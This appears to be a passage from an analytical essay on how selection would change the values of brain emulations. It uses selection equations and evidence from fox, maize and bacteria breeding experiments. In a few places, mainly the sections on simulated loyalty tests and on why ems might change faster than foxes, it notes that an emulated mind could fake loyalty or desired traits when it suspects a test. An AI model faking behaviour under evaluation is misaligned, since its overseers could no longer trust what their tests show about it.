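| 1 month | 12 | 11 | 9 |
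| 3 months | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Some jobs would take a month or more to show results, and training time would then hardly affect the length of a round. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson estimates that machine shops and factories now need one to three months to make a mass of machines like those they contain. An owner who judged factory managers by how quickly their factories reproduced could complete four to 12 rounds a year.

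Most jobs would probably give quicker results. Hanson guesses that about 80 per cent of em work would be office work, and much of it would serve other ems who run at similar speeds. An accountant whose clients are kilo-ems could gain or lose a reputation in hours of objective time. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson also argues that fields that depend only moderately on physical processes can spend more to compensate, and so slow down only modestly. But spending more on tests that run side by side would let a firm compare more candidates at once without making the crop grow faster.

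A firm could also copy the trainees whom em clients liked best after a subjective month, then correct the choice when the final results arrived. That would allow more rounds, but each would select partly for making a good early impression.

Firms could also avoid waiting by testing loyalty in simulations. Hanson expects ems to agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they cannot distinguish from reality. An em in an unusual situation would then suspect a test and behave especially reliably. This would be useful to employers, but it makes the test a poor guide to values, because a disloyal em who suspects a test behaves just like a loyal one. Tests that needed a realistic cast would also be expensive, because a simulated colleague who can think costs as much to run as any other em.

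For traits that take a career to show, a firm could test an em by running it faster than it would run on the job. Hanson notes that ems could learn about their own futures by watching older copies who do the same work. A lender could create an older copy on purpose, then hire the young version knowing how it would turn out. At a speed-up of a million, a century takes 53 minutes. The firm would have to run the whole team at that speed on closely packed hardware, and the team would see the outside world barely move. A century in a sealed office might reveal boredom, resentment or weakening loyalty, but not how well an em would judge a market or get on with a human client.

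## Selection theory: how many rounds would be enough

An employer who trains a new template every five subjective years could complete about 200 selection rounds in an objective year at a speed-up of 1,000. Those rounds might change the workforce's values slightly or almost completely, depending on how strongly each round favours some minds over others. For two competing lineages, an equation relates the strength of selection to the number of rounds.

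### The share equation

Suppose lineage A makes up a share p of all workers and its rivals make up the rest. In one round, employers multiply A's numbers by one factor and its rivals' numbers by another. The ratio of A to its rivals, p ÷ (1 − p), is then multiplied by the first factor divided by the second. The size of the whole workforce cancels out, so the result is the same whether the economy is growing or every new copy replaces an old one.

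The *advantage per round* is the natural logarithm of the factor by which A outgrows its rivals. Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of the ratio rises by the same amount in every round, and:

**rounds needed = change in ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ advantage per round**

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane (1957) gives an equivalent equation for organisms that reproduce by cloning in *The Cost of Natural Selection*. The equation fits brain emulations well because a copy inherits everything about its original.

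When a lineage rises from 0.1 per cent of workers to 99.9 per cent, its ratio to its rivals goes from 1:999 to 999:1. The natural logarithm of that ratio rises by 13.8, from −6.9 to +6.9. If the lineage doubles relative to its rivals every round, its advantage is ln 2, or 0.69, and the rise takes 20 rounds. If it gains 10 per cent a round, the rise takes 145 rounds, and at 1 per cent it takes 1,390. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

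| Starting share | Change in the logarithm to reach 99.9 per cent | Rounds at a twofold advantage | Rounds at 10 per cent | Rounds at 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9.1 | 13 | 96 | 915 |
| 1 per cent | 11.5 | 17 | 121 | 1,160 |
| 0.1 per cent | 13.8 | 20 | 145 | 1,390 |
| One in a million | 20.7 | 30 | 217 | 2,080 |
| One in 8 billion | 29.7 | 43 | 312 | 2,990 |

The number of rounds a type needs to spread depends much more on how strongly each round favours it than on how rare it is at the start. A type that starts a thousand times rarer needs only 50% more rounds, but a type with a tenth of the advantage needs about ten times as many.

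The equation also gives the advantage a lineage needs to make the same rise in a fixed number of rounds. In ten rounds, about the number of century-long careers in an objective year, it has to outgrow its rivals fourfold each time. With 40 rounds it needs an advantage of about 41 per cent, and with 200 rounds about 7 per cent.

Most of the visible change happens in the middle of the process. At a 10 per cent advantage, a lineage takes 49 rounds to grow from 0.1 to 10 per cent of workers, another 46 to reach 90 per cent, and another 49 to reach 99.9 per cent. The lineage would still be a small minority if the era ended after 50 rounds, but would make up more than 90 per cent of workers if it ended after 100. A twofold difference in the number of rounds, which is modest given the uncertainty in these estimates, could therefore determine whether the workforce's values had changed.

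### When the better lineage gets only the new places

Selection could happen even if every em kept its job and hardware for good. Lineage A could take over by getting all the new computers, because each doubling of the population would halve the old lineages' share. After ten doublings, those lineages would make up 1/1,024 of the population.

If A started at 0.1 per cent, this is the same rise as in the earlier example, but the first doubling covers half of the logarithmic distance by taking A to half the population. The other nine doublings cover the rest. The old lineages would still hold 6 per cent of places after four doublings and 0.8 per cent after seven, so growth alone would give A the large majority of places even in a fairly short era.

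The example assumes that A can do every new job. A lineage of contract lawyers cannot take new plumbing jobs, so several lineages would probably share the growth, each in its own trade. The example also assumes that the old lineages get none of the new jobs. If they got a tenth of them, their share of all jobs would fall towards a tenth but never below it, however long the economy grew. A quota of new jobs for the old lineages would therefore limit how far this kind of selection could go.

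### How a small edge could decide everything

The share equation takes the advantage as given. In biology the advantage comes directly from reproduction, so a gene that raises the number of surviving offspring by 3 per cent has an advantage of about 3 per cent. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky (2007) uses the standard formula that a new gene with advantage s takes 2 ln(N) ÷ s generations to spread through a population of N. The formula is the share equation applied to a type that starts as one individual in N and ends as all but one. For a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 100,000, it gives 768 generations. Yudkowsky points out that a successful business does not have to spread this way, because investors give it more capital and competitors copy it.

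Shulman argues that selection would go further in an em economy. Once copying had pushed wages down to the cost of renting hardware, a new lineage that was modestly more productive could afford slightly higher rent than anyone else. As it expanded, it would bid the rent above what its rivals earned, and those who lived on their wages would have to stop running. In a perfectly competitive market, the rivals' numbers would fall to zero in a single round. Haldane's equation has the same limiting case, in which the old type leaves no offspring and selection finishes in one generation.

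Real markets would fall somewhere between the gene and the perfect auction. One way to express this, which Shulman does not use, is to let E be the percentage by which a lineage's numbers grow, relative to its rivals, for each 1 per cent of extra productivity:

**advantage per round = E × ln(productivity of A ÷ productivity of its rivals)**

With a 3 per cent edge, the rise from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent takes 467 rounds if E is 1, as it is for genes, 47 if E is 10, and five if E is 100. Whether 200 rounds are enough therefore depends more on how sharply employers and landlords respond to small differences than on the length of the era.

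#### Friction

Hanson's own account of wages includes some friction. He told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job must fall to the sum of the hardware cost, the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that job.

The cost of training protects incumbents in trades that need few copies. Suppose a newcomer needs five subjective years of training for a career of a century. If there is work for only one copy, training adds 5 per cent to the newcomer's costs, which outweighs a 3 per cent edge because the incumbent has already paid for its own training. If there is work for a thousand copies, training adds 0.005 per cent, which is too little to protect the incumbent. Where very few ems can do a job well, an em with no serious competitor can also keep its post whatever its motives are.

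Regulation could also slow selection, depending on the rule. Hanson accepts that a minimum wage could keep pay up, but employers who had to pay every worker the same would have even more reason to hire the most productive. Selection for productivity would continue, but willingness to work for very little would no longer be an advantage.

#### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Employers can reward a 3 per cent edge only if they can detect it. Suppose they pair workers at random, give both the same job and replace the loser with a copy of the winner. A's workers are 3 per cent better on average, but luck gives the results of single jobs a standard deviation of 30 per cent. The next table shows how long A takes to rise from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent when each test averages more jobs.

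| Jobs in each test | Contests that A wins | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 per cent | 245 |
| 100 | 76 per cent | 27 |
| 1,000 | 99 per cent | 14 |

Even with a perfect test, selection would take 13 rounds, because each winner replaces only one loser per round. The larger tests would take human employers years, but copies of an em can do 1,000 jobs side by side in the time it takes to do one. This gives ems a testing advantage over every human workforce, at least for jobs that are short and easy to score.

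More trials reduce the effect of luck, but they don't correct a bad measure. If clients cannot tell sound legal advice from confident legal advice, a test of 1,000 cases will select efficiently for confidence.

#### Values that affect the work

Shulman's argument is about productivity, so it applies most clearly to motives that make ems more productive. His main example is willingness to be deleted after a short task, which he thinks could raise output severalfold.

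This motive may not be rare. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the faculty accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. He notes that this is only a rough guide, because the question covers a person's future self, not copies living at the same time. If a third of the first ems accepted deletion, and this made them three times as productive, their lineages would reach 99.9 per cent in seven rounds even with E at 1. They would need 11 rounds if 1 per cent accepted it, and 19 if one in a million did.

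Most values probably affect output much less. A motive that raised productivity by 0.1 per cent would need nearly 14,000 rounds with E at 1, and about 140 even with E at 100. A motive with no effect on productivity would spread or disappear depending on whether the winning minds happened to have it. If the best accountant loves opera, most accountants may soon love it too, because her copies keep her tastes. The workforce's values could therefore change enormously in a few rounds without getting closer to equilibrium in most respects.

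### Sorting the minds that already exist

In all the examples so far, the favoured type already exists, so selection only has to sort existing minds. If firms scanned only the most robot-like people, as Caplan expects in his Econlib post, much of the sorting would happen before any em started work, and choosing well whom to scan could replace many rounds of selection.

Suppose that a trait varies between people along a bell curve, and that each standard deviation of it doubles a lineage's copies per round. Sorting then raises the workforce's average by 0.69 standard deviations in each round. If a thousand people have been scanned, the highest scorer is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the workforce gets close to that person's level in five or six rounds. If each standard deviation adds only 10 per cent more copies, it takes about 40 rounds.

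After that the change stops. When nearly all workers are copies of one person, the remaining differences between them come mostly from luck and circumstance, and selecting among them does not change what the next copies inherit. Haldane makes the same point about a pure line, a population whose members are all genetically identical.

Sorting also achieves less when competition favours many traits at once. Haldane's example is the peppered moth, whose light form became easy for birds to see after soot blackened the trees. Birds could halve the share of the more conspicuous moths in a single day. If ten other independent traits had been under equally strong selection at the same time, only one in 1,024 moths of the original type would have survived, and the species would presumably have died out.

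Ems would not die out under strong selection, because a firm can keep one candidate in 1,024 and copy it 1,024 times. But selection can only copy candidates that already exist. Suppose that competition favours 20 independent traits, each of which half of all people have. Only about one person in a million has all 20, and the best of a thousand scanned people will typically have 17. With 100 such traits, the best of a thousand will have about 66. Selection among the scanned people could therefore finish within days and still leave the workforce well short of equilibrium, and the shortfall grows with the number of traits that affect success.

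Hanson predicted in a 1994 essay that selection would leave most ems valuing life even when it is hard or short. Many people already feel this way, so sorting could probably achieve it. It is less clear that anyone alive has all the attitudes that would suit an em working in a team of its own copies at a thousand times human speed.

### Building motives that nobody has yet

To go beyond the best mind available, selection needs new differences in every round. Animal breeders have a standard equation for this:

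**change in the average = heritability × selection differential**

The *selection differential* is the gap between the average of the individuals who reproduce and the average of their whole group. *Heritability* is the fraction of that gap that reappears in the next generation. A cow may give a lot of milk because of her genes or because she had good pasture, but her calves inherit only the genes.

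Heritability should be high for ems, because copies inherit habits, memories and moods as well as the traits people get from their genes. Only luck in the test does not carry over. The selection differential is a bigger problem, because it is zero among identical copies until training, experience or modification makes them different. Farm animals have less of this problem, since sexual reproduction reshuffles the parents' genes in every generation.

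As an illustration, we can measure some value in units of its standard deviation among the people who were scanned. Suppose five years of varied training makes copies of one em differ by a tenth of this unit, half of any lead in the test is luck, and the firm copies the best of 1,000 trainees. The change per round is then 0.5 × 3.2 × 0.1, or 0.16 units, where 3.2 is roughly how many standard deviations the best of 1,000 trainees is expected to score above their average.

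Firms would test output more often than values. When they select on output, the value changes only to the extent that it correlates with output. If the correlation is 0.1 and the lasting differences in the value are again a tenth of a unit, the value changes by 0.1 × 3.2 × 0.1, or 0.032 units, per round.

| What the firm tests | Change per round | After 10 rounds | After 40 rounds | After 200 rounds |
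|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value itself | 0.16 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 32 |
| Output, which is weakly linked to the value | 0.032 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 6.4 |

Under these assumptions, deliberate selection for a value would pass the most extreme of a thousand scanned people after 20 rounds, and selection for output would take 100. The equation assumes that training can produce as much new variation in the last round as in the first. This becomes less believable the further a mind moves from anything human, so nobody should take the figure of 32 literally. The size of the change also depends directly on how much five years of training can alter an adult's values, which nobody has measured by training many copies of one person.

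### Haldane's limit on the speed of replacement

Biologists have long argued about another possible limit. While a better gene spreads, some individuals die, or fail to reproduce, who would have survived if they had carried it. Haldane added up these "selective deaths" over the whole process. For a clonal population the total is roughly:

**selective deaths = −ln(p₀) × population size**

The total number of deaths from selection depends mainly on p₀, the favoured type's share of the population at the start. The total is 4.6 times the population if the type starts at 1 per cent, 9.2 times if it starts at one in 10,000, and 13.8 times if it starts at one in a million. The strength of selection hardly matters as long as it is fairly weak, because weaker selection causes fewer deaths in each generation but takes more generations. *Haldane's Dilemma* (Nelson, 2015) gives the example of a population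 of 1,000 in which one individual carries a gene with a 1 per cent advantage. Selection removes about ten individuals in the first generation and 6,900 by the end.

Replacing a gene usually takes more deaths in animals with two copies of each gene, because the second copy can hide the effect of the first. Haldane took a typical total to be 30 times the population. If a species can lose only a tenth of each generation in this way, it can replace one gene about every 300 generations. At that rate, an em era of 200 rounds would not complete a single replacement.

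Ems escape this limit almost entirely. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, trace the corrections that other biologists made to Haldane's argument. Haldane had compared the average individual with an ideal one that carried every favoured gene, and such an individual probably does not exist. Warren Ewens instead used the fittest individual likely to be present, which brought the interval down from 300 generations to about 20 in a typical case. Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein avoided the comparison altogether by asking how many spare offspring a population has:

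**minimum generations between replacements = −ln(p₀) ÷ ln(k)**

In this formula, k is the number of offspring per adult that selection can act on. With k at 1.1 and a starting share of one in 10,000, replacements must be at least 97 generations apart. If a firm can make 1,000 copies of any worker in a round, the interval falls to 1.3 rounds, and with a million copies it falls below one round.

Matheson and colleagues also tested Haldane's assumption that selection can account for only a tenth of deaths. They used an experiment that grew 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, in eight environments. Between 8.5 and 95 per cent of deaths were selective, depending on the conditions. The plants did not grow as they would in the wild, and Nelson maintains that the limit still constrains slow breeders such as mammals. Neither point matters much for ems, whose copies cost little. Haldane's sum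 gives the number of workers who would lose their places during a change of values, but it doesn't show that the change would take long.

### Steps that have to wait for one another

Evolution also depends on useful mutations arising and spreading. Yudkowsky notes that a new mutation with a 3 per cent reproductive advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading, because its few early carriers may die by bad luck. An employer can avoid most of these losses by saving a promising copy and testing it again.

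Selection also takes longer when one change is useful only after another. In Yudkowsky's example, gene B gives a 5 per cent advantage only to individuals who also have gene A. While only 1 per cent of the population has A, the average benefit of B is 0.05 per cent, so B can barely spread until A is common. If each step has a 10 per cent advantage and starts at 0.1 per cent, three such steps take about 435 rounds. A firm that replaced its whole workforce with the best copy each time would need only one round per step. An attitude that depended on a chain of 50 changes would then take 50 rounds, and adding more ems would not reduce that number.

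Even when the steps are independent, a much larger population adapts only somewhat faster. In a species that reproduces by copying, two useful changes that arise in different individuals cannot come together in one descendant, so their lineages compete and one of them loses. In *The Speed of Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations*, Wilke uses a mathematical model and finds that adaptation speeds up only with the logarithm of population size, and even more slowly in extremely large populations. Under the logarithmic rule, going from a million individuals to a billion makes adaptation about 50 per cent faster. Trillions of ems would therefore not make up for a shortage of rounds. However, the model assumes random changes, and firms could do better by choosing their experiments and by teaching one lineage what had worked for another.

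The favoured values may also change before they spread through the workforce. If output doubles every month, 200 training rounds a year amount to about 17 per doubling. Suppose each doubling changed the economy enough to favour a new type of worker, which began as 0.1 per cent of the workforce. To reach 99.9 per cent before the next change, that type would have to outgrow its rivals by a factor of about 2.3 in every round. If selection were slower, the workforce would always lag behind these changes.

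The biologist P. J. Darlington argued that Haldane had overestimated the cost of selection, but that complex organisms in changing environments still never finish adapting. He thought most of them are only a little better than their competitors for the time being. The same could be true of em lineages. An employer choosing between two accountants needs the one who is better this month, even if both are far from the best that selection could eventually produce.

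## Breeding and laboratory experiments: what ten, a hundred or many thousand rounds achieved

Selection theory can predict how much a given number of rounds would change a population's values only if we know how much one round changes them. Nobody can measure that for ems yet, but breeders and biologists have measured the effect of selection on traits in other species, sometimes for more than a century. In their experiments, each round is one generation.

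### The Siberian foxes

The closest case to choosing workers by temperament is a fox-breeding programme that the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started in 1959 at the Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk. He wanted to find out whether selecting for tameness alone would also produce the floppy ears, curly tails and other features common in domestic animals. According to *Early Canid Domestication*, by his colleague Trut (1999), Belyaev expected tameness to matter more than any other quality for an animal's life among people.

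Belyaev began with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. An experimenter put a hand into each fox's cage and watched how it reacted. According to *Human Social Evolution*, most of the founders were aggressive, fearful or both, and a few were calmer and more curious. Only the friendliest animals bred, about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females in each generation, as *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports.

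The breeders sorted the foxes into three classes: those that fled or bit, those that put up with petting, and those that wagged their tails and whined at people. In the sixth generation they had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, as dogs do. Elite pups behaved this way before they were a month old.

| Generation | Elite share of pups | Average fox compared with the elite standard |
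|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 per cent | 2.1 standard deviations below |
| 7 | 10 per cent | 1.3 below |
| 10 | 18 per cent | 0.9 below |
| 20 | 35 per cent | 0.4 below |
| About 30 | 70 to 80 per cent | 0.5 to 0.8 above |
| 58 (in 2017) | About 70 per cent | 0.5 above |

The first two shares come from Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog*, the next two from Trut's report as quoted in A Medley of Potpourri's *Domesticated red fox* (2020), and the last from Trut's account in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. The right-hand column is calculated by assuming that tameness follows a bell curve of constant width. On that assumption, average tameness rose about 2.6 standard deviations between the sixth and the thirtieth generation, or 0.11 per generation. It rose about 0.3 per generation up to the tenth and only 0.05 per generation over the next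 ten.

The share of elite foxes has hardly changed since the thirtieth generation, but the foxes may have kept getting tamer, because the share doesn't measure gains among foxes that are already elite. Foxes brought in from other farms might also have held the share down, although accounts of the programme disagree about whether the breeders brought any in.

Trut and Belyaev also had to rule out the possibility that pups learned tameness from their mothers. In the 1970s the group swapped newborn pups between tame and aggressive mothers, transplanted embryos and crossed the two lines. The University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project* reports that the results showed a genetic basis for both kinds of behaviour. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a separate comparison between ordinary Finnish farm foxes and the offspring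 of foxes from a line selected for more than 30 generations. The tame foxes were more willing to eat from a person's hand, and had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood both before and after being caught and restrained. Each group had fewer than 20 animals.

### How tame the first foxes already were

Belyaev's foxes came from farm stock, although popular accounts often say he turned wild foxes into pets in ten generations. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces their ancestors to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the late 1800s. A 1922 photograph shows a fur promoter, Leo Frank, holding one in his arms. Frank supplied 65 pairs to start the Russian industry in 1928, and Belyaev later picked exceptionally calm animals from its farms. *Missing history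 of a modern domesticate* (Rando, Alexander and colleagues, 2024), which Trut co-authored, supports this history, having found only North American types of maternally inherited DNA in 369 farm foxes.

It is less certain how much the Canadian farmers had already selected for temperament. *Being a Dog* describes more than 50 generations of selection for docility. Lord and colleagues found no record of anyone deliberately selecting foxes for friendliness, but the farmers did select for behaviour as well as fur, and experts of the time thought docile foxes bred better.

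Lord and colleagues conclude that Belyaev's foxes changed quickly because the population already had the variation he needed. Two of his other projects are consistent with this. Rats from a population living close to people changed markedly within 13 generations. Wild river otters mostly failed to breed in captivity, and he gave up on them.

Much of the argument since then has been about physical traits such as ears and tails. Trut and others wrote critical letters, and *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) argued that Lord and colleagues had used criteria that were too strict, though it agreed that there is little evidence that one set of genes produces all the traits together. This dispute doesn't affect the finding that the selected foxes became much friendlier, but it does limit what the foxes can show about ems. The experiment is evidence of how quickly selection can make a rare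 temperament common, but provides little evidence of how quickly it can create a new one.

The first ems would be more like the farm foxes than the otters. Firms would scan people who were already good at working for others, so the most cooperative temperaments would probably be present from the start. Lord and colleagues also warn that chance alone could explain large genetic differences between the selected and unselected foxes, because both populations were small. Chance could also produce large differences in an em workforce descended from a few people.

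### A century of maize

The longest selection experiment on a crop began in 1896, when C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois set out to change the oil and protein content of maize kernels. He started four lines from one variety, Burr's White, one each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. Each year the breeders analysed individual ears and planted seed from about one ear in five. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, reviews the results up to 2005, after 106 generations of selection for high oil and 105 for high protein.

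| Line | Kernel content at the start | After about 100 generations | Did the response stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 4.7 per cent | 20 to 22 per cent | No |
| Low oil | 4.7 per cent | About 1 per cent | Yes |
| High protein | 10.9 per cent | 27 to 32 per cent | No |
| Low protein | 10.9 per cent | About 4 per cent | Yes |

The ranges reflect differences between Dudley's field trials and the rounded figures in *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize*. *The Effects of Selection* (1915), an early note on the experiment, reports 14.8 per cent protein in the high-protein line after at most 17 years, so the line had made about a quarter or less of its eventual gain by then.

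Neither low line made progress after generation 76. The low-oil line had almost no oil left to lose, and the low-protein line had probably reached the minimum protein a seed needs to survive, according to *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*. The high lines had no such limit, and the high-oil line gained 0.22 percentage points per generation in its first nine generations and still gained 0.16 points per generation between generations 59 and 100.

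By generation 61 the two oil lines differed by 34 times the spread among ears of the original variety, and the protein lines by 19 times. All four lines lay outside the range of unselected maize. Dudley says that progress was much greater than expected from the original variety's genetic variation. His main explanation is that many genes affect each trait and that the favourable versions were rare at the start. He estimated that the oil lines differed at about 69 places in the genome and the protein lines at about 173. Each generation of crosses could bring a few more favourable versions together in one plant.

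When the breeders reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations, most of the lines moved back, so their genetic variation had not run out. The high-protein line gained almost twice as much per generation after the breeders began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, probably because the extra nitrogen let plants with genes for more protein produce it.

Selection for one trait also changed others. As oil in the high-oil line rose from 16 to 22 per cent between generations 65 and 100, its starch fell from 44 to 34 per cent. Nobody had selected for less starch, but a kernel has limited room. An em's waking hours are also limited, so a firm that selected for devotion to work could reduce a worker's interest in everything else without testing for it.

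### Bacteria after 60,000 generations

Richard Lenski's experiment with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* resembles em copying more closely, because the bacteria reproduce without sex. In 1988 he started 12 populations from a single ancestor. Each day researchers move 1 per cent of every culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can later thaw them to compete against their descendants. They measure fitness as the descendants' growth rate divided by the ancestors' when both grow in the same flask.

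Twenty years before 2018 or so, an evolutionary biologist might have expected the bacteria to reach their best possible fitness after a few thousand generations, as *Microbial Experimental Evolution* remarks. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested this with more than 1,100 competitions, using nine of the populations at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations. They compared two curves that earlier work had fitted to the first 50,000 generations, where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

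**w = 1 + 0.7007 × t ÷ (t + 4,431)**

**w = (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.095**

The first curve levels off at 1.70, while the second rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit. Average fitness rose in all nine populations over both intervals. The total gain from 40,000 to 60,000 generations was 5.1 per cent. The first curve predicted 1.3 per cent and the second 3.9 per cent.

| Generations | Fitness on the curve with a limit | Fitness on the curve without one |
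|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.002 | 1.005 |
| 200 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |

On the curve without a limit, half of the gain made by generation 60,000 had come by about generation 4,800. The later improvements are small, but the data show that a population can still be improving after tens of thousands of rounds in an unchanging environment. They cannot show that fitness will rise for ever.

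The bacteria also had no variation to select from at the beginning. Each population came from one ancestor and had to wait for useful mutations, so it gained only 3 to 7 per cent in 200 generations. Populations that developed unusually high mutation rates improved faster, as the researchers had predicted. The equivalent for em firms would be a large programme of experiments on training or on the emulated brain.

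The nine populations did not converge on the same fitness either, although they shared an ancestor and an environment. One of the experiment's 12 populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the medium that the others cannot use. If separate em lineages behaved the same way, identical competition could leave them with different motives for a very long time.

Fitness here measures success against rivals, so higher fitness does not mean that the bacteria do better on their own. When they grow in separate flasks, the evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor, which *The stagnation paradox* says people often miss. A lineage of ems could likewise beat its rivals by being good at winning contracts, yet add little to output.

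### A common scale for fast and slow change

The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compares such cases by counting change in standard deviations per generation, a unit he calls the haldane. Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, defines it as:

**rate = difference between the averages ÷ (standard deviation × number of generations)**

He first takes logarithms of the measurements so that a mouse and a whale can be compared on the same scale. At a rate of 0.1, people would become about a centimetre taller in one generation.

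His clearest example of deliberate selection is an experiment on mice by the geneticist D. S. Falconer, who bred six lineages for large size and six for small over 23 generations, with six more as controls. The next table adds rough figures for the foxes and the maize. The fox figure assumes a bell curve. The maize figures use the spread of the original variety and assign half the gap between the high and low lines to each.

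| Population | Generations | Standard deviations per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Maize, oil | 61 | 0.28 |
| Maize, protein | 61 | 0.16 |
| Mice bred for small size | 23 | 0.14 |
| Mice bred for large size | 23 | 0.11 |
| Foxes bred for tameness | 24 | 0.11 |
| Historical studies of living species | 10 to 100 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Fossil lineages | 100 to 1,000,000 | 0.000001 to 0.01 |

Fossil species seem to change thousands of times more slowly than laboratory mice. Gingerich argues that this is mostly an effect of averaging over long periods, in which populations change in one direction and then back. When he corrected for the length of the interval, all the sources indicated a change of at least 0.2 standard deviations per generation.

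He uses mammal body size to show why so much movement leaves so little trace. The gap between a 3-gram shrew and a 100-tonne whale is only about 100 standard deviations. At 0.1 standard deviations per generation in a constant direction, a lineage could cross it in 1,000 generations. If the direction changed at random, species would still spread across the whole range in about 65,000 generations, less than 1 per cent of the time mammals have had since the dinosaurs died out. After that, they could only move within its limits.

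The direction of selection matters just as much for ems. Suppose each of 200 rounds moved some motive by 0.1 standard deviations. If every round moved it the same way, the total change would be 20 standard deviations, but if each round's direction were random, the typical change would be about 1.4. Employers whose needs changed with every doubling of the economy could select hard in every round and still leave average values close to where they started.

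### What these results mean for ten, forty or two hundred rounds

Ten to forty rounds of strong, consistent selection can change behaviour greatly. In a group of foxes that began mostly fearful, almost a fifth of the pups sought out human company after ten generations, and most did after thirty. An objective year is long enough for ten kilo-em careers or forty upbringings, so it would leave room for changes of this size. A firm that ran 200 rounds of template training would have twice as many rounds as the maize breeders had.

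The 0.16 units per round used earlier to illustrate deliberate selection for a value is within the range that breeders have achieved. This only weakly supports the figure, because breeders selected on genetic variation, whereas an em firm's variation would come mostly from training.

A resting point, where selection no longer changes a trait, is much harder to reach. The maize lines selected for low oil or low protein reached one after about 76 generations, but only because oil and protein cannot fall below a minimum. Some em traits have similar limits. An em cannot for long accept a wage that doesn't cover its hardware, and it cannot be willing to end a copy more than 100% of the time. Selection might push such traits to their limits within one era. Traits without an obvious limit, such as skill at managing other ems, seem more like oil content in the high-oil maize line, which was still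 rising after 106 generations.

The bacteria took about 25 years to reach 60,000 generations. At a speed-up of 1,000, the same number of training rounds would take 300 calendar years if each lasted five subjective years. Rounds of one subjective day would fit into about two months, but they could select only for traits that a day's work can reveal. An era of one or two years is therefore very unlikely to bring values to equilibrium.

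### Why ems might change faster or slower than foxes

Selection on existing temperaments should be much faster among ems than among foxes, because ems can be copied. In the sixth generation of foxes, 2 per cent of the pups were elite. A breeder who could copy foxes could have filled every cage in the seventh generation with copies of the friendliest pup, and would not have needed 30 generations.

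Copying, however, gives up the mixing of genes that let the maize change so much. Dudley's estimates imply that a typical set of genes from Burr's White had the favourable version at about 15 of the 69 places that affect oil, and that the best of a thousand such sets would have had about 26. Copying the best set would have ended progress there after a single round. Crossing plants year after year kept combining favourable genes for a century, which em firms could not do.

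A single institute also selected the foxes for one quality for almost 60 years. Ems would have thousands of employers who wanted different things. These employers could select more strictly, keeping one candidate in a thousand where the maize breeders kept one ear in five, but their choices would partly cancel out unless the market as a whole kept rewarding the same motive.

Foxes, maize and bacteria also do not know that anyone is selecting them. A month-old fox pup does not lick a hand in order to be chosen for breeding, and the researchers could check its temperament with embryo transplants and hormone tests. An em would know it was being selected, and could fake the desired behaviour as easily as a disloyal em could fake loyalty in a test. An employer could examine the em's simulated brain for something like the foxes' lower cortisol, but would first have to work out what to look for.

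An em could also change on purpose. If it saw that employers preferred cheerful workers, it could practise being cheerful, and after some years it might really become cheerful. Its rivals could do the same without any of them losing a job, so the whole workforce could change in fewer rounds of selection than the foxes needed.

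## Human societies and markets: how quickly competition has changed values

The behaviour that succeeds in human societies has changed several times, whereas breeders apply the same test to every generation. Hanson argues from this history that human values have lagged behind the changes, and that the values of ems would catch up.

### Hanson's "dreamtime"

Hanson argues in *This is the Dream Time* that people in rich modern societies act on false beliefs and unhelpful values more than people of any other period, past or future. He calls a value unhelpful if it leaves people with fewer descendants in the long run. He takes the name from the Aboriginal Australian idea of a sacred time whose events set the laws and values of later society.

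Hanson's main evidence is the fall in birth rates. In farming societies, richer people tended to have more children. They now have fewer, although they could afford more. He argues that farming changed how people lived faster than genes could follow, and that industry changes it faster than even culture can follow. Wealth also weakens the penalty for mistakes. A farmer who wasted a harvest on a false belief could starve, but an office worker can hold the same belief and live comfortably to old age.

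In a 2010 post reprinted in *Our Past*, a collection of his writing on Arjun Panickssery's website, Hanson says that ten thousand years is too short for forager minds to have adapted anything like fully to farming. He thinks farmers relied on religion, honour, politeness and the fear of punishment to make people do things that felt unnatural. In his view, these pressures eased as industry made people richer, and attitudes drifted back towards those of foragers.

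If Hanson is right, farmers behaved differently from foragers for about 400 generations while their preferences changed much less. The same could happen to ems. He suggests that religious ems might more easily accept deletion when a more efficient version of themselves appears. Employers could then get the behaviour they wanted with little selection, but it might not last if ems became rich.

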